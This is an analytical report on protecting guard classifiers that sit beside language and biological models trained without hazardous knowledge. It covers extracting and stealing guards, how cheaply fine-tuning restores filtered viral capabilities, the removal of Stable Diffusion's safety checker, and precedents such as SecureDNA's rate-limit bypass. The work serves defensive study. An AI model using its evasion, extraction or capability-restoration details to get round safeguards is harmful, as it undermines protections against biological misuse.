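This will probably work less well with text, for two reasons. First, a molecule generator can combine familiar parts into a substance that was not in its training data, and the structure is the whole answer. A laboratory procedure needs many facts that a generator trained without hazardous knowledge may never produce, and the guard's score can only be used to select among the texts the generator does produce. Second, a toxicity model estimates a property of the molecule itself, whereas a guard estimates whether a text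 belongs to a forbidden category, so steering towards a high guard score could produce text that looks alarming but is wrong.

That second reason becomes weaker as guards improve. A guard that can tell a working procedure from a broken one would be a much better guide to whether a procedure works than one that reacts to alarming phrases, especially if it could also judge unfinished answers. Suppose a procedure has ten steps and the generator has a one-in-ten chance of guessing each. Guessing them all at once would take about ten billion attempts on average, but it would take only about a hundred if a perfect guard could check each step before the next. Real guards are nowhere near that precise, but the example shows why the most knowledgeable guards need the most protection.

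### Protections and their costs

The easiest way to protect a guard is to return only its decision and withhold the scores that make extraction quick. Chatbot users rarely need the scores, but when the guard blocks a harmless request without explanation, the user will find the mistake hard to correct or appeal. A developer can still give the scores and explanations to its own staff and approved testers.

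Rate limits and account review slow anyone who collects decisions in bulk. If an attack that needed 650 queries with scores needed 100 times as many without them, an account limited to 1,000 requests a day would take 65 days to complete it. This estimate favors the attacker, because a language-model guard is far more complex than the models Tramèr and colleagues copied. The queries would also attract attention, because finding the boundary between what a hazard guard allows and what it blocks requires many requests close to that boundary. But attackers can spread their queries over several accounts, and strict limits inconvenience honest customers who process large collections of documents.

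Adding noise is a poor way to protect a guard from copying. Random changes to scores make copying harder, but they only help if the service returns scores. Random changes to decisions cause many errors. If a guard misses 2% of hazardous exchanges and the developer reverses 1% of its decisions at random, the miss rate rises to about 3% and the guard refuses about 1% of harmless exchanges. By comparison, Anthropic's probe cascade flagged 0.05% of real traffic. An attacker could also average out the noise by repeating a question, unless the service always gives the same decision for the same request.

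A thief would learn much less from a stolen encoder than from a stolen generative model. A knowledgeable model on an isolated machine could label the training examples, and a small encoder trained on them could then serve as the guard in deployment. Rathi and Radford's small detectors suggest that this is practical for recognizing a topic. However, the encoder would be less accurate near the boundary between harmless and hazardous science, where Sharma and colleagues' larger guards did better.

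A milder compromise is to use a smaller language model as the guard. In Lek and colleagues' comparison of public guards, the 0.6-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3Guard ranked unsafe text nearly as well as the 8-billion-parameter version, averaging 92.7 against 94.1 out of 100. But it correctly passed only 68% of harmless prompts that contained alarming words, such as one about killing a mosquito, compared with 80% for the larger version. Larger guards aren't always better, since Google's 27-billion-parameter ShieldGemma did worse than both on the ranking test. A small specialized guard may be good enough to block a whole topic, but the developer would need to test it on weapons science.

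Keeping the guard's weights separate from the generator's, on different servers and under different staff, protects against someone combining them, but it delays answers. Answers in Sharma and colleagues' sample of real traffic averaged about 607 tokens. If the generator paused every 20 tokens for a guard on another site, and each check took 30 milliseconds, an average answer would take about 0.9 seconds longer. A probe is harder to separate because it reads the generator's activations, but it contains very little information by itself.

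None of this helps if the developer distributes the guard. *PRADA* notes that companies sometimes install models on customers' devices and rely on device security to keep the models confidential. Researchers have already recovered the contents of a publicly released image safety filter. *HybridMolGen*, which describes another molecule generator, acknowledges that its method could produce toxic compounds. It announces plans to release the trained model with safety constraints and to offer an online service. The service can enforce those constraints, but anyone who downloads the model may be able to remove or reverse them.

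After the MegaSyn experiment, Ekins and his colleagues proposed controlling access to such systems through waiting lists and services that limit what users can generate. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thought such regulation could be premature without evidence that the technology readily helps people develop weapons. Her objection is weaker when a company is protecting its own guard, because the company can restrict access to the guard without limiting anyone's research.

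### Whether a small guard is easier to steal

A thief could copy a small guard's weights more easily than a large generator's because the file is smaller. An 8-billion-parameter guard takes up about 16 gigabytes, and an encoder the size of ModernBERT-Large takes up less than one. A generator with a trillion parameters, a size chosen for illustration, would take up 2,000 gigabytes. At 100 megabits a second, the encoder would take about a minute to copy, the larger guard 21 minutes and the generator 44 hours. The thief could also run either guard on much cheaper hardware than the generator would need.

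Limiting how much data can leave the servers is a useful defence for large models, but it is less effective for a guard because the guard is so small. With a limit of 20 gigabytes a day, stealing the generator would take 100 days, while stealing the 16-gigabyte guard would take less than a day.

If the guard runs on its own servers, the developer can set a much lower limit on their outgoing data, because they only have to send out decisions. At a generous 100 bytes each, a million exchanges a day would need 0.1 gigabytes. With the limit set at that amount, copying the guard would take 160 days. Separate servers could therefore make a small guard harder to steal over a network than the generator, whose servers have to send out long answers. They would not stop an employee with access to the storage from copying the guard.

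The guard is also harder to copy than the chatbot for someone who can only query the service. The chatbot's answers contain plenty of text for training an imitation, while the guard returns one decision at a time.

The harm from a stolen guard depends on how much of its hazardous knowledge open-weight models already contain. If one of them contains as much, the thief mainly gains a way to practise evading the guard. If none does, the guard may be the most dangerous file on the live service, because the generator was trained without that knowledge. A developer could test this before release by training a copy of the guard to answer questions about the hazard and comparing its answers with those of the best open models.

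## Case reports from released open-weight models

When a developer publishes its generator's weights, every downloaded copy keeps the effects of hazard filtering, because the filtering shaped the weights. The guard is a separate program, so whoever runs the generator decides whether to run the guard too. A company that builds a customer-service chatbot may keep it to avoid embarrassment, but someone who wants dangerous answers will leave it out. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, by Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, notes that users can simply remove safety classifiers placed around open weights.

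In the m × u model, removing the guard sets m to 1, so residual harm equals u, the usefulness of the generator's answers. The developer can no longer respond to misuse by suspending accounts, learning from blocked requests or retraining the guard, and it can't recall the released copies. Attackers can also raise u by training the generator themselves, so the value of filtering depends on how long the model remains without hazardous knowledge.

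### Stable Diffusion's removable checker

Stable Diffusion, which makes images from written descriptions, is an early example of a widely used generator released with a separate guard, called the safety checker. Stability AI announced a controlled release for researchers on 10 August 2022 and released the model publicly 12 days later. According to *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* (Rando, Paleka and colleagues, 2022), the safety checker was added only three days before the public release.

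The checker examines each finished image. A model called CLIP converts the image into an embedding, a list of numbers v that represents its content. CLIP represents words in the same way, so a picture of a dog has an embedding close to that of the word "dog". The checker stores the embeddings c₁ to c₁₇ of 17 forbidden concepts and blacks out the image if, for any of them,

(v · cᵢ) / (|v| |cᵢ|) > θᵢ,

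where θᵢ is the threshold for that concept. It also stores three "special care" concepts. If an image is close to one of these, the checker lowers the 17 thresholds and so becomes stricter.

The developers published the 17 embeddings without the words they stood for. Rando and colleagues recovered the words by comparing the embeddings with those of many candidate words, matching 15 exactly and the other two almost perfectly. All 17 referred to sexual content, and the special care concepts referred to children. The checker did not check for violence, even in images of children, and simple rewording could get sexual images past it. It also blocked 8 of 15 attempts at a harmless picture of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit.

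The developers said they had hidden the words to limit users' exposure to explicit content. Rando and colleagues thought the secrecy did more harm than good, because companies building on the model could not tell they needed their own check for violence. The recovered list contained only ordinary words, so it was not dangerous in itself, but a guard trained on detailed answers about weapons could reveal dangerous information.

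Many users switched off the checker with a small change to the public code, so they didn't have to fool it. Stability AI then trained version 2.0, released in November 2022, on images it had screened for explicit material. Users complained that this version was worse at drawing people, and about two weeks later the company released version 2.1, which it had trained further on a less strictly filtered set. Many users stayed with the older versions and trained their own variants of them.

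Rando and colleagues predicted that curating the training images would probably prevent unsafe uses much better than any output filter. Version 2.0 supports this prediction in one respect, since changing a line of code could not restore what the model had never learned. But filtering its training images could not affect the unfiltered versions that people already had, so a filtered release limits misuse only if no comparable unfiltered model is already public.

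### How long ignorance lasts

In a fine-tuning attack, an outsider trains a released model on the kind of material its developer removed from its training data. O'Brien and colleagues did this to their own models with the WMDP-Bio forget set, for up to 10,000 steps (adjustments of the model's parameters) and 305 million tokens. Attackers had consistently undone earlier safeguards within several hundred steps, and often fewer. The filtered models remained substantially resistant throughout the longer attack.

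O'Brien and colleagues concede that this is not much training. Anyone who can run 100 steps already has the hardware, code and skill to run thousands more. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one of these attacks costs about $50 in computing time, and conclude that an attacker with suitable data could reverse the filtering for less than $100. They assume 10,000 steps are enough to restore the lost knowledge, but O'Brien and colleagues claim only that their models resisted for that long, so a full restoration might cost more.

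Data may be a greater obstacle to an attacker than computation. WMDP's datasets and tests reportedly cost over $200,000 to make. O'Brien and colleagues infer that a good set of training documents could require tens of thousands of dollars and a lot of expert time. Actually hazardous material could be even harder to assemble. But they don't know how the quality of the documents affects the attack. If a hastily collected set of papers worked nearly as well as one chosen by experts, data would be a much weaker barrier.

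The method of filtering also affects durability. Rathi and Radford compared filtered models with a model treated with RMU, which suppresses a subject after training. They fine-tuned each on biomedical papers until it predicted medical text as well as an unfiltered model. The table shows how much text the 1.8-billion-parameter models needed, relative to the RMU model.

| Safeguard | Text needed to restore medical ability |
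|---|---|
| RMU | 1 |
| Removing whole documents | 1.5 |
| Leaving medical tokens visible but unrewarded | 3 |
| Hiding medical tokens | 13 |

Most of filtering's advantage in this test came from filtering individual tokens. Removing whole documents, as O'Brien and colleagues did, was only modestly more durable than RMU. They found that document filtering resisted tampering more than ten times as well as safeguards added after training, but they tested different safeguards and measured answers to questions instead of text prediction. The two results leave considerable doubt about how much durability document filtering alone provides.

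The RMU model also appeared to have the least knowledge before the attack. Its error on medical text started well above that of the filtered models, then fell steeply almost as soon as fine-tuning began. A developer that tests only the release version of a model, without fine-tuning it, could therefore choose the less durable safeguard.

### Publishing the guard

If attackers mainly lack data, the guard's training set is one of the worst things a developer could publish. It contains dangerous questions with complete answers, which are closer than scientific papers to what an attacker wants the model to write. Publishing it could undo the filtering of the generator released alongside it. O'Brien and colleagues published their filtering code but withheld the documents they had removed.

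Guards for general harms have been released more freely. *RSafe* (2025) describes GuardReasoner, whose makers released both the guard and its training set of 127,000 labelled examples. Other researchers can therefore find mistakes and retrain the guard. Publishing the training data does little damage when the examples concern insults or common crimes, but it would be much riskier if they included detailed answers about biological weapons.

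Releasing a guard's weights can be less risky when the guard is built from a model that anyone can already download. Meta built Llama Guard 3, which checks both requests and answers, from one such model, the general-purpose Llama 3 8B. The guard therefore probably gives an attacker little beyond a way to practise evading services that rely on it.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard is a pair of open-weight reasoning models, with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters, that classify text according to a policy (*Runtime Verification of Multiple Natural Language Criteria for Agent Governance*, 2026). The company running the guard writes the policy in ordinary language and includes it in the prompt, so the guard needs no fixed list of forbidden subjects. *Reasoned Safety Alignment* (2025) tested the smaller model with a policy based on Llama Guard's 14 hazard categories. Under several jailbreak attacks,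 it performed better than Llama Guard but worse than a generator that the researchers had trained to check its own answers.

OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss-safeguard from gpt-oss, its general-purpose open-weight models of the same two sizes. It had filtered gpt-oss's pretraining data, particularly for hazardous biosecurity knowledge, so the guard is built on models that were meant to lack some knowledge of biological threats. O'Brien and colleagues found that OpenAI and other large developers had mentioned such filtering without giving precise details of what they removed or how well it worked, so it is unclear how much of this knowledge the guard lacks.

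A written policy can only partly fill that gap, because the guard must still identify which laboratory steps the policy forbids. If the filtering worked well, the guard may, like Rathi and Radford's probes, detect the subject but be poor at distinguishing harmful questions about it from harmless ones. A host could add technical details to the policy, but a policy detailed enough to be effective might itself be sensitive.

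Some evidence suggests that gpt-oss still knows a good deal about biology, or can learn it. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company fine-tuned the larger model as an attacker might, to see how capable it could become in biology. On most tests, at least one existing open model scored nearly as well without that training. By this measure, a guard made from gpt-oss is unlikely to be an unusually valuable source of biological knowledge, though the finding comes from OpenAI's own tests.

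Once a guard's weights are released, its knowledge of the hazard becomes partly a liability, because an attacker who can fine-tune the guard to answer questions doesn't need the filtered generator. A guard is safer to publish if it knows no more about the hazard than existing open models do, but it may then be weakest on the questions where a filtered generator most depends on an informed guard.

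### Biological models trained without viruses

Biological sequence models offer a more direct test of filtering, because their developers have released filtered weights and other researchers have tried to restore the missing abilities. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026) describes a model trained on 9 trillion base pairs of DNA. Its developers left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes humans. BioNews' *Evo 2 marks first year* reports that the released model produced only random DNA when prompted for the excluded viruses.

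Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter genome language model on the genomes of 110 viruses that infect humans. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a sequence better. DNA has four letters, so guessing at random gives a perplexity of 4. On 12 viruses left out of the fine-tuning, median perplexity fell from 3.83 to 3.55. Fine-tuning on viruses that infect bacteria instead lowered it to 3.73, and the difference between the two fine-tuned models was not statistically significant.

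The model also became slightly better at predicting which mutations would help an unfamiliar virus escape antibodies. It scored 0.59 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect predictor scores 1, while an existing specialized tool scored 0.8. Black and colleagues had cut the longest sequence the model could process from a million letters to 4,096, which may have weakened the model. Their results show that fine-tuning can restore some of the model's ability, but they are weak evidence that it produces a useful tool for an attacker.

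*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) found a faster recovery when the training and test viruses were close relatives. After 50 steps of training on other species in the same genus (a group of closely related species), the model predicted an unseen species about as well as harmless DNA of a kind it had seen in pretraining. It generalized much less well between genera. In one family of viruses, 1,000 steps lowered perplexity on an unseen genus by about 20%, but in another, 2,000 steps made no significant difference.

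Wei and colleagues also found that some information remained after the filtering. They trained linear probes on Evo 2's activations to predict the effects of mutations and how deadly a virus was, without fine-tuning the model. The probes did about as well as a comparison model trained on unfiltered data. Evo 2's developers had cited its poor predictions about human viruses as evidence of limited knowledge, but a model can give poor answers while its activations still hold information that a small classifier can use.

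Neither study had an unfiltered copy of Evo 2 for comparison. Maiwald and colleagues made such a comparison by training protein models of up to 3 billion parameters with and without viral proteins. Filtering harmed viral predictions more in larger models and left other predictions largely intact. Fine-tuning on the removed proteins then restored almost all of the lost performance.

The table compares the costs of these attacks, excluding skilled labour and data collection. It prices Wei and colleagues' computing time at $4 per hour on an H100 processor, the rate Maiwald and colleagues used for their protein models.

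| Filtered model | Further training | Approximate cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues' language model | 10,000 steps on biothreat papers | $50 | Substantial resistance remained |
| Evo 2, in Wei and colleagues' tests | 50 steps on related species | $3 | Predicted an unseen species about as well as harmless DNA |
| Evo 2, in Wei and colleagues' tests | 2,000 steps on many viruses | $116 | Approached an unfiltered protein model at predicting the effects of mutations |
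| Maiwald and colleagues' largest protein model | 12–20 processor-hours on viral proteins | $47–79 | Matched the unfiltered model at predicting viral proteins |

In Maiwald and colleagues' experiments, restoring the 3-billion-parameter model took roughly three to six times as much computation as restoring one with 650 million parameters. The share of pretraining data needed for recovery also rose with model size, whereas Rathi and Radford found that it fell in larger language models. Even if a much larger protein model cost a hundred times as much to restore, the total would be about $8,000, which is not much for a well-funded group.

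Lack of data is also a weaker barrier in biology, because public databases already contain most of the relevant sequences and a developer who leaves them out of training can't prevent others from downloading them. Maiwald and colleagues see more promise in restricting access to sequence data, since their models mostly had to be trained on a viral family to predict it well. However, fine-tuning a filtered model on permitted laboratory results about non-viral proteins closed 63% of its original gap with the unfiltered model in predicting the effects of viral mutations. The unfiltered model also improved with the same training, so it stayed ahead.

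GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* concludes that when the weights and the data are both public, filtering slows or deters attackers but does not block them. It notes that fine-tuning such models has historically taken time and skill. That barrier will weaken if coding agents can do more of the work.

Attackers may also choose a model that nobody filtered. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, from the policy institute CSIS, counts the Evo series among only a handful of biological design tools with any safeguards of this kind. *Extending protein language models to a viral genomic scale* describes models trained on data that includes human pathogens. The models' developers consider them less risky than Evo because they analyse sequences rather than generate complete new ones, so they wouldn't replace Evo for every purpose.

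### Partial remedies after release

The most reliable way to keep a guard in place is to host the generator behind it. *Protein Set Transformer* gives the example of AlphaFold 3, a molecular structure predictor whose web server blocks predictions for certain viral proteins. Users can't switch that rule off. But hosting gives up much of the purpose of open weights, since researchers can't freely alter the model or run it on confidential data without sending that data to someone else.

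A developer could instead publish the filtered generator and keep a guard trained on hazardous knowledge on its own servers, where honest companies could use it to check their traffic. This would protect the guard's weights and training data and let the developer update it for everyone at once. It would help a hospital or school prevent misuse by its own users, but it wouldn't stop someone from running the generator privately without the guard.

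Licence terms have a similar limit. OpenAI released gpt-oss under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence with a usage policy. A stricter licence could require any company offering the model to the public to run an approved guard, which would give the developer grounds to act against a careless host. But such a licence would be hard to enforce against someone who downloads the weights anonymously, and it would probably not deter someone planning a biological attack.

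Staged release gives researchers time to find weaknesses before everyone has the weights. Rando and colleagues recommend it, though Stable Diffusion's lasted only 12 days, and the safety checker was missing for most of them. *The time window before biological AI spreads* calls for governance of an embargo period for biological models and argues that tests during that period should consider what a model might learn from additional data. The developer of a model trained on filtered data is well placed to run such tests because it still has the documents it removed. It could fine-tune the model on them, as an attacker would. If the dangerous ability returned too easily, the developer could still withhold the weights from the public, which it can't do after release.

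Checks outside the model can still work when nobody runs the guard. Someone who has restored a biological model's hazardous capabilities may need to order materials, and companies that make DNA can screen those orders, though CSIS expects screening based on lists of known threats to miss new AI-generated sequences. These checks help only when an attacker needs a supplier that screens orders, so they offer less protection when the attacker already has the materials or when the harmful output is information.

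## Precedents: institutions that separate detection from knowledge

Governments, arms inspectors, DNA suppliers and online platforms all run checks that should not reveal the secret behind them to the person or machine doing the checking. A developer who pairs a language model trained without hazardous knowledge with a guard classifier that has that knowledge faces a similar problem and can borrow some of their methods.

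### Classified information

The main US rules on access to classified information come from the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009). The Department of Defense's *Original Classification Authority and Writing a Security Classification Guide* (2025) still applies them. A person needs an official finding of eligibility, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know, which means that they require specific information for a lawful government task. A security clearance alone is therefore not enough.

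Only a few officials may decide that a new piece of information is secret. Everyone else applies their decisions using a classification guide, which lists the information to protect on a subject and gives each item a secrecy level and an end date. A guide resembles the written policy that a developer can give a guard classifier, because people who understand the secret write the guide for people who may understand less.

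According to the Department of Defense manual, if a classification guide is too vague, its users will make their own interpretations and classify too much or too little. But a precise guide reveals exactly what the department wants to hide. Some guides are therefore Secret or Top Secret, and in some cases even a guide's existence is classified. The department's central repository excludes Top Secret guides and any that the responsible official considers too sensitive to share automatically. The executive order also lets officials omit the usual reason for classifying a document if stating it would reveal more. A company faces the same choice when it decides whether its guard should explain a refusal.

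Security classification only partly separates checking from knowing, because the person who marks a document still has to read it. The need-to-know rule limits how many secrets each person learns.

Automated guards come closer to a full separation. NIST, the US standards agency, defines a guard as a computer system that acts as a gateway between two information systems with different security policies. Under this definition, both systems trust the guard to control transfers. NIST's glossary entry for *cross domain solution (CDS) filtering* describes inspecting data as it crosses and deciding whether it meets a policy set in advance. *Shedding Light on Cross Domain Solutions* distinguishes systems that transfer data this way from those that only let a user view another network.

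Security requirements reproduced by STIG Viewer (2015) list the filters such a gateway may use. They include checks on file types, metadata and hidden content, and "dirty word filters", which search for terms that should not leave the network. The requirements also restrict who may configure the filters, which is a sensible precaution because a list of forbidden terms would show an outsider what to look for.

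A word filter needs a list of terms but not the secrets they refer to. Suppose a secret aircraft has the code name Bluebird. The filter stores only that word, so a thief who copied the list would learn little about the aircraft. But the filter would block a birdwatching club's newsletter that mentioned bluebirds, and let through a detailed description of the aircraft that never used its name. O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist would also reveal little if copied, but it can block harmless text that contains a listed term and miss hazardous text that doesn't.

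The executive order also lets officials classify a compilation of unclassified items if together they reveal something that none reveals alone. A word filter can't enforce this rule, because enforcing it requires knowing what the items reveal together. A language guard that checks each exchange separately can't enforce it either.

Critics have faulted the classification system both for leaking secrets and for creating too many of them. The Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526* notes that WikiLeaks published more than 600,000 classified Defense Department documents and that Congress passed the Reducing Over-Classification Act in 2010. To limit unnecessary secrecy, the executive order directs officials to leave information unclassified if they seriously doubt that it needs classifying, and to choose the lower level if they doubt which one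 applies. The order also encourages people with access to challenge markings they think are wrong and provides for impartial review.

A user whom a guard refuses has no comparable right and usually can't see the rule behind the refusal. A developer could let a few vetted outside scientists see the rules and a sample of refusals, and challenge mistakes on users' behalf.

### Nuclear warhead verification

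Under a disarmament treaty, inspectors may need to confirm that an object awaiting dismantlement is a real warhead, but the country that owns it will not let them learn how it works. One solution is an information barrier, a device that takes detailed radiation measurements and shows only whether the object passes or fails. It may test for general attributes, such as the presence of plutonium, or compare the object with a stored template of a known warhead.

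Both sides have to trust the device. The owner worries that it might leak the measurements, and the inspectors worry that the owner has rigged it to show a pass. The inspectors would like to take it apart after a measurement, but the owner can't allow that then.

Glaser, Barak and Goldston proposed a way round this in *Nature* in 2014. Their protocol is a physical version of a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *ZKPs* (2020) explains the idea with X-ray-style films on which the owner has already exposed the inverse image of the object. A second exposure, through the object itself, adds the positive image to the negative and leaves the film a flat grey. With detectors that count particles, the steps are:

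1. The two sides choose a reference object that the inspectors already accept as a real warhead, for example one that they picked from a deployed missile.
2. The owner prepares two sealed sets of detectors and preloads both with the inverse of the warhead's pattern.
3. The inspectors choose at random which set goes behind the reference object and which goes behind the object under test.
4. A source sends particles through each object, and each detector adds the particles that arrive to its preloaded count.
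5. The inspectors read the totals and accept the object if every detector in both sets shows the same agreed number.

In this invented example there are three detectors behind each object, and the agreed total is 10,000.

| | Detector 1 | Detector 2 | Detector 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preloaded count | 7,000 | 3,000 | 5,000 |
| Added through a real warhead | 3,000 | 7,000 | 5,000 |
| **Total for a real warhead** | **10,000** | **10,000** | **10,000** |
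| Added through a fake | 6,000 | 6,000 | 5,000 |
| **Total for the fake** | **13,000** | **9,000** | **10,000** |

The inspectors see only the totals. For a real warhead these are the same everywhere, so they contain no information about its shape or materials.

The owner could try to cheat by preloading one set to suit the fake, with counts of 4,000, 4,000 and 5,000. If the inspectors place that set behind the fake and the honest set behind the reference object, every total is 10,000 and the fake passes. If they place the sets the other way round, both objects give uneven totals. The cheat therefore has a one in two chance of passing one round, but less than a one in a thousand chance of passing ten rounds, each with new detectors and a new random choice.

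Particle counts also fluctuate randomly, typically by about the square root of their average, so a total of 10,000 would vary by about 100. If the owner preloaded exactly 7,000 and 3,000, only the added particles would fluctuate, by about 55 at the first detector and 84 at the second. Inspectors who repeated the test many times could calculate the secret counts from those fluctuations. The owner therefore has to let the preloaded counts vary in the same random way, so that every total fluctuates by the same amount.

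The preload must be kept as secret as the warhead's design, because anyone who has it can work out the design. A successful test adds particles that erase the preload's pattern, so the checking device holds the dangerous information only briefly and is safe to inspect afterwards. A language guard doesn't become safe to inspect after use, because it needs to keep its knowledge for the next request.

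The protocol proves only that two objects match, so it depends on the inspectors' confidence in the reference object. If an honest owner positions a real warhead slightly wrong, the totals come out uneven and could reveal part of its outline. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) turned the proposal into a physical system, but that system is still some way from use under a treaty.

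*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) applies zero-knowledge proofs to records instead of objects. Each country commits to its warhead data in a form that hides the contents but prevents later changes, then proves that the hidden records comply with the treaty. The system combines different countries' hash functions, so neither side has to rely solely on the other's cryptography. So far it is a prototype with a simulation. The proofs can show that the records are consistent, but inspectors would still have to check that they match the real warheads.

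### DNA screening with a hidden list

Companies that make DNA to order have to protect their customers' sequences, which may be trade secrets. They also have to keep secret what their screening looks for, because a complete, readable list would help someone avoid detection. SecureDNA, a free screening system launched in 2022, tries to protect both.

*A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips and colleagues, 2024) describes software that runs at the DNA company. It cuts each order into short overlapping pieces, some only 30 letters long, and checks whether any piece exactly matches an entry in a database. The entries come from known pathogens and toxins, and from altered versions that the system's makers expect to work the same way. *Exact-match search with functional variant prediction enables automated DNA screening* (Gretton, Wang and colleagues,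 2024) covers how these variants are predicted. Scientists make the difficult judgment in advance, when they decide which variants to include, so the daily check only has to compare strings of letters.

Comparing hashes of the order and the database would not keep either one secret, because the pieces of DNA being compared are short. A hash is a code computed from data that can't be reversed directly, but someone could hash every possible piece and look for matches. DNA has four letters, so there are 4³⁰, or about 10¹⁸, possible pieces of 30 letters. A thousand machines that each hashed a billion pieces a second could try them all in about two weeks. Adding a secret key to the hash would stop anyone without the key from doing this, but the company and the database holder would both need it, and each could then recover the other's data.

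SecureDNA gives the key to a third party, the keyserver, which helps compute each hash without seeing what it is hashing. Let M(x) be a number derived from a piece of DNA, k the keyserver's secret key and β a random number that the company chooses:

1. The company sends M(x)^β, which hides the piece.
2. The keyserver raises this to the power k and returns M(x)^(βk).
3. The company cancels β and is left with M(x)^k, the finished hash.

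A toy version uses arithmetic modulo 23, which keeps only the remainder after dividing by 23. Take M(x) = 3, β = 4 and k = 5. The company calculates 3⁴, which leaves 12, and sends 12 to the keyserver. The keyserver calculates 12⁵, which leaves 18, and returns 18. Raising to the power 3 cancels the earlier power of 4 here, so the company calculates 18³ and gets 13, which equals 3⁵, the hash it wanted. The keyserver received only the 12, which could have come from a different piece with a different β. The company never learned k, although it could easily have worked it out with numbers this small. The real system uses numbers so large that nobody is known to be able to do so.

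A single keyserver would attract attackers, so SecureDNA splits the key among several. In one arrangement, any three of five servers can jointly compute a hash, but the shares held by any two reveal nothing about the key. The servers also replace their shares regularly, so an attacker would have to break into three of them between replacements.

| Party | What it learns |
|---|---|
| Customer | Whether the company will fill the order, and possibly which known hazard it resembles |
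| DNA company | The full order, and which parts match a publicly known hazard |
| Keyservers | How many pieces someone is checking, but not their contents or the result |
| Database holder | The length of the order, its hashed pieces and which hashed entries they match |
| Curator | The hazards in readable form |

Baum and colleagues intended scientists to be able to add threats without showing them to one another, so that nobody would know the complete readable list. In the working system, a curator does hold the list, according to *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System* (Sherman, Romano and colleagues, 2025). Somebody also has to recognize a new threat before it can be added. The system therefore still needs people with hazardous knowledge, although it hides that knowledge from nearly everyone who runs the check.

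When Baum and colleagues wrote, every hazard in the database was already public, and only the choice of variants was hidden. The MIT Media Lab explains that the makers pick variants at random so that nobody can tell how much they would have to change a sequence to avoid a match, and that large changes are likely to disable a pathogen.

The developers' tests suggest that the check is accurate. They screened 67 million base pairs of DNA from orders in the United States, Europe and China. The system denied 0.41% of sequences, and every denied gene was closely related to the hazard it matched. A guard that reads text would be hard to make this accurate, because harmless text about a pathogen can share most of its words with harmful text.

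Sherman and colleagues found a weakness in SecureDNA that did not require breaking its cryptography. SecureDNA limits how many pieces of sequence each company can check, because otherwise someone could learn the encrypted list by trying enough sequences. But the keyservers and the database could not reliably confirm who was contacting them. If an attacker got an honest company to connect to a corrupted server, the attacker could pose as that company and bypass the limit. SecureDNA adopted the researchers' fix in version 1.1.0. The list's security depended on identifying users reliably, as would the security of a language guard that relies on account limits to prevent copying.

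SecureDNA has given differing accounts of how much the secrecy of its database matters. A manuscript on its website calls for protecting the database "at the highest possible level while preserving usability". When Sherman and colleagues presented their attack, the team replied that this goal was not very important, partly because most known hazards are in public documents, and that secrecy mattered chiefly for the few newly discovered ones. The team cared more about keeping orders private, which companies require before they will adopt the system. Sherman and colleagues still consider the database's secrecy important, and point out that a much simpler design would be enough if it were not needed.

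Screening has larger gaps that cryptography cannot close. Sherman and colleagues note that a malicious buyer can use a supplier that doesn't screen or buy a synthesis machine for less than $50,000. Baum and colleagues expect protein-design software to produce working sequences that resemble nothing on the list, and they accept that screening will eventually fail against such designs. They suggest offering design tools only as hosted services and logging hazardous designs so that the database can include them, which would hand the problem back to the developers of those tools.

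### Known abuse images

Online platforms search for known images of child sexual abuse without giving their staff a collection of the images. An organization with legal permission to hold the images turns each one into a hash and shares the hashes. A platform hashes each upload and looks for a match among the shared hashes.

People crop, resize and recompress pictures, so platforms use perceptual hashes, which stay similar when the image stays similar. SecureDNA's scrambling would be useless here because changing one letter changes the whole result. Microsoft's PhotoDNA produces 1,152 bits for each image, and NeuralHash, which Apple released in 2021, produces 96.

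A hash that preserves similarity must also preserve some information about the picture. Microsoft at first claimed that nobody could reconstruct an image from its PhotoDNA hash, according to *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* (2024), but a later blog post disputed this. *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools* (2024) reports partial reconstructions from PhotoDNA, NeuralHash and two other systems, using an image generator trained on 1,000 images and their hashes. The reconstructions were imprecise, but they could show hair length, face shape and some of the background.

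Shorter hashes leak less information about a picture, but they still leak some. *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing* (2021) reports that a classifier could infer at least approximate information about a picture's content from its NeuralHash value alone. This is unsurprising because the hash has 96 bits, and picking one category out of a thousand takes only about ten.

Even a blurred image reconstructed from a hash could harm the person shown, so a platform should treat its list of abuse-image hashes as sensitive. The same reasoning applies to a guard that stores numerical representations of hazardous passages. Those representations would have to preserve enough meaning to match a reworded passage, and the more meaning they preserved, the more a thief might recover from them.

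A hidden list also makes errors and misuse harder to detect. A platform that has only hashes can't tell whether an entry comes from an abuse image, a family photograph added by mistake or a political image that a government wants to suppress. It has to trust whoever maintains the list, or have a person review the upload after a match. The hidden concepts in Stable Diffusion's safety checker caused a similar problem. A developer that keeps its guard's rules secret would need an independent body to inspect them.

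### Why these methods do not transfer to a language guard

These precedents mostly check for a fixed target. A word filter has a list of terms, an inspector has a reference warhead, SecureDNA has a database of short sequences, and a platform has a list of known images. Once experts have settled the target, cryptography or hardware can hide it. A language guard, however, has to recognize an idea in new wording.

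SecureDNA handles variation by listing variants in advance, and Baum and colleagues estimate that a database could hold as many as 10¹⁴ entries with only about one random false alarm a month. Language varies too much for this approach. If a paragraph has 20 phrases and a writer could word each in five ways, it has 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion, possible versions, nearly enough to fill the database. Translating it into another language would produce trillions more.

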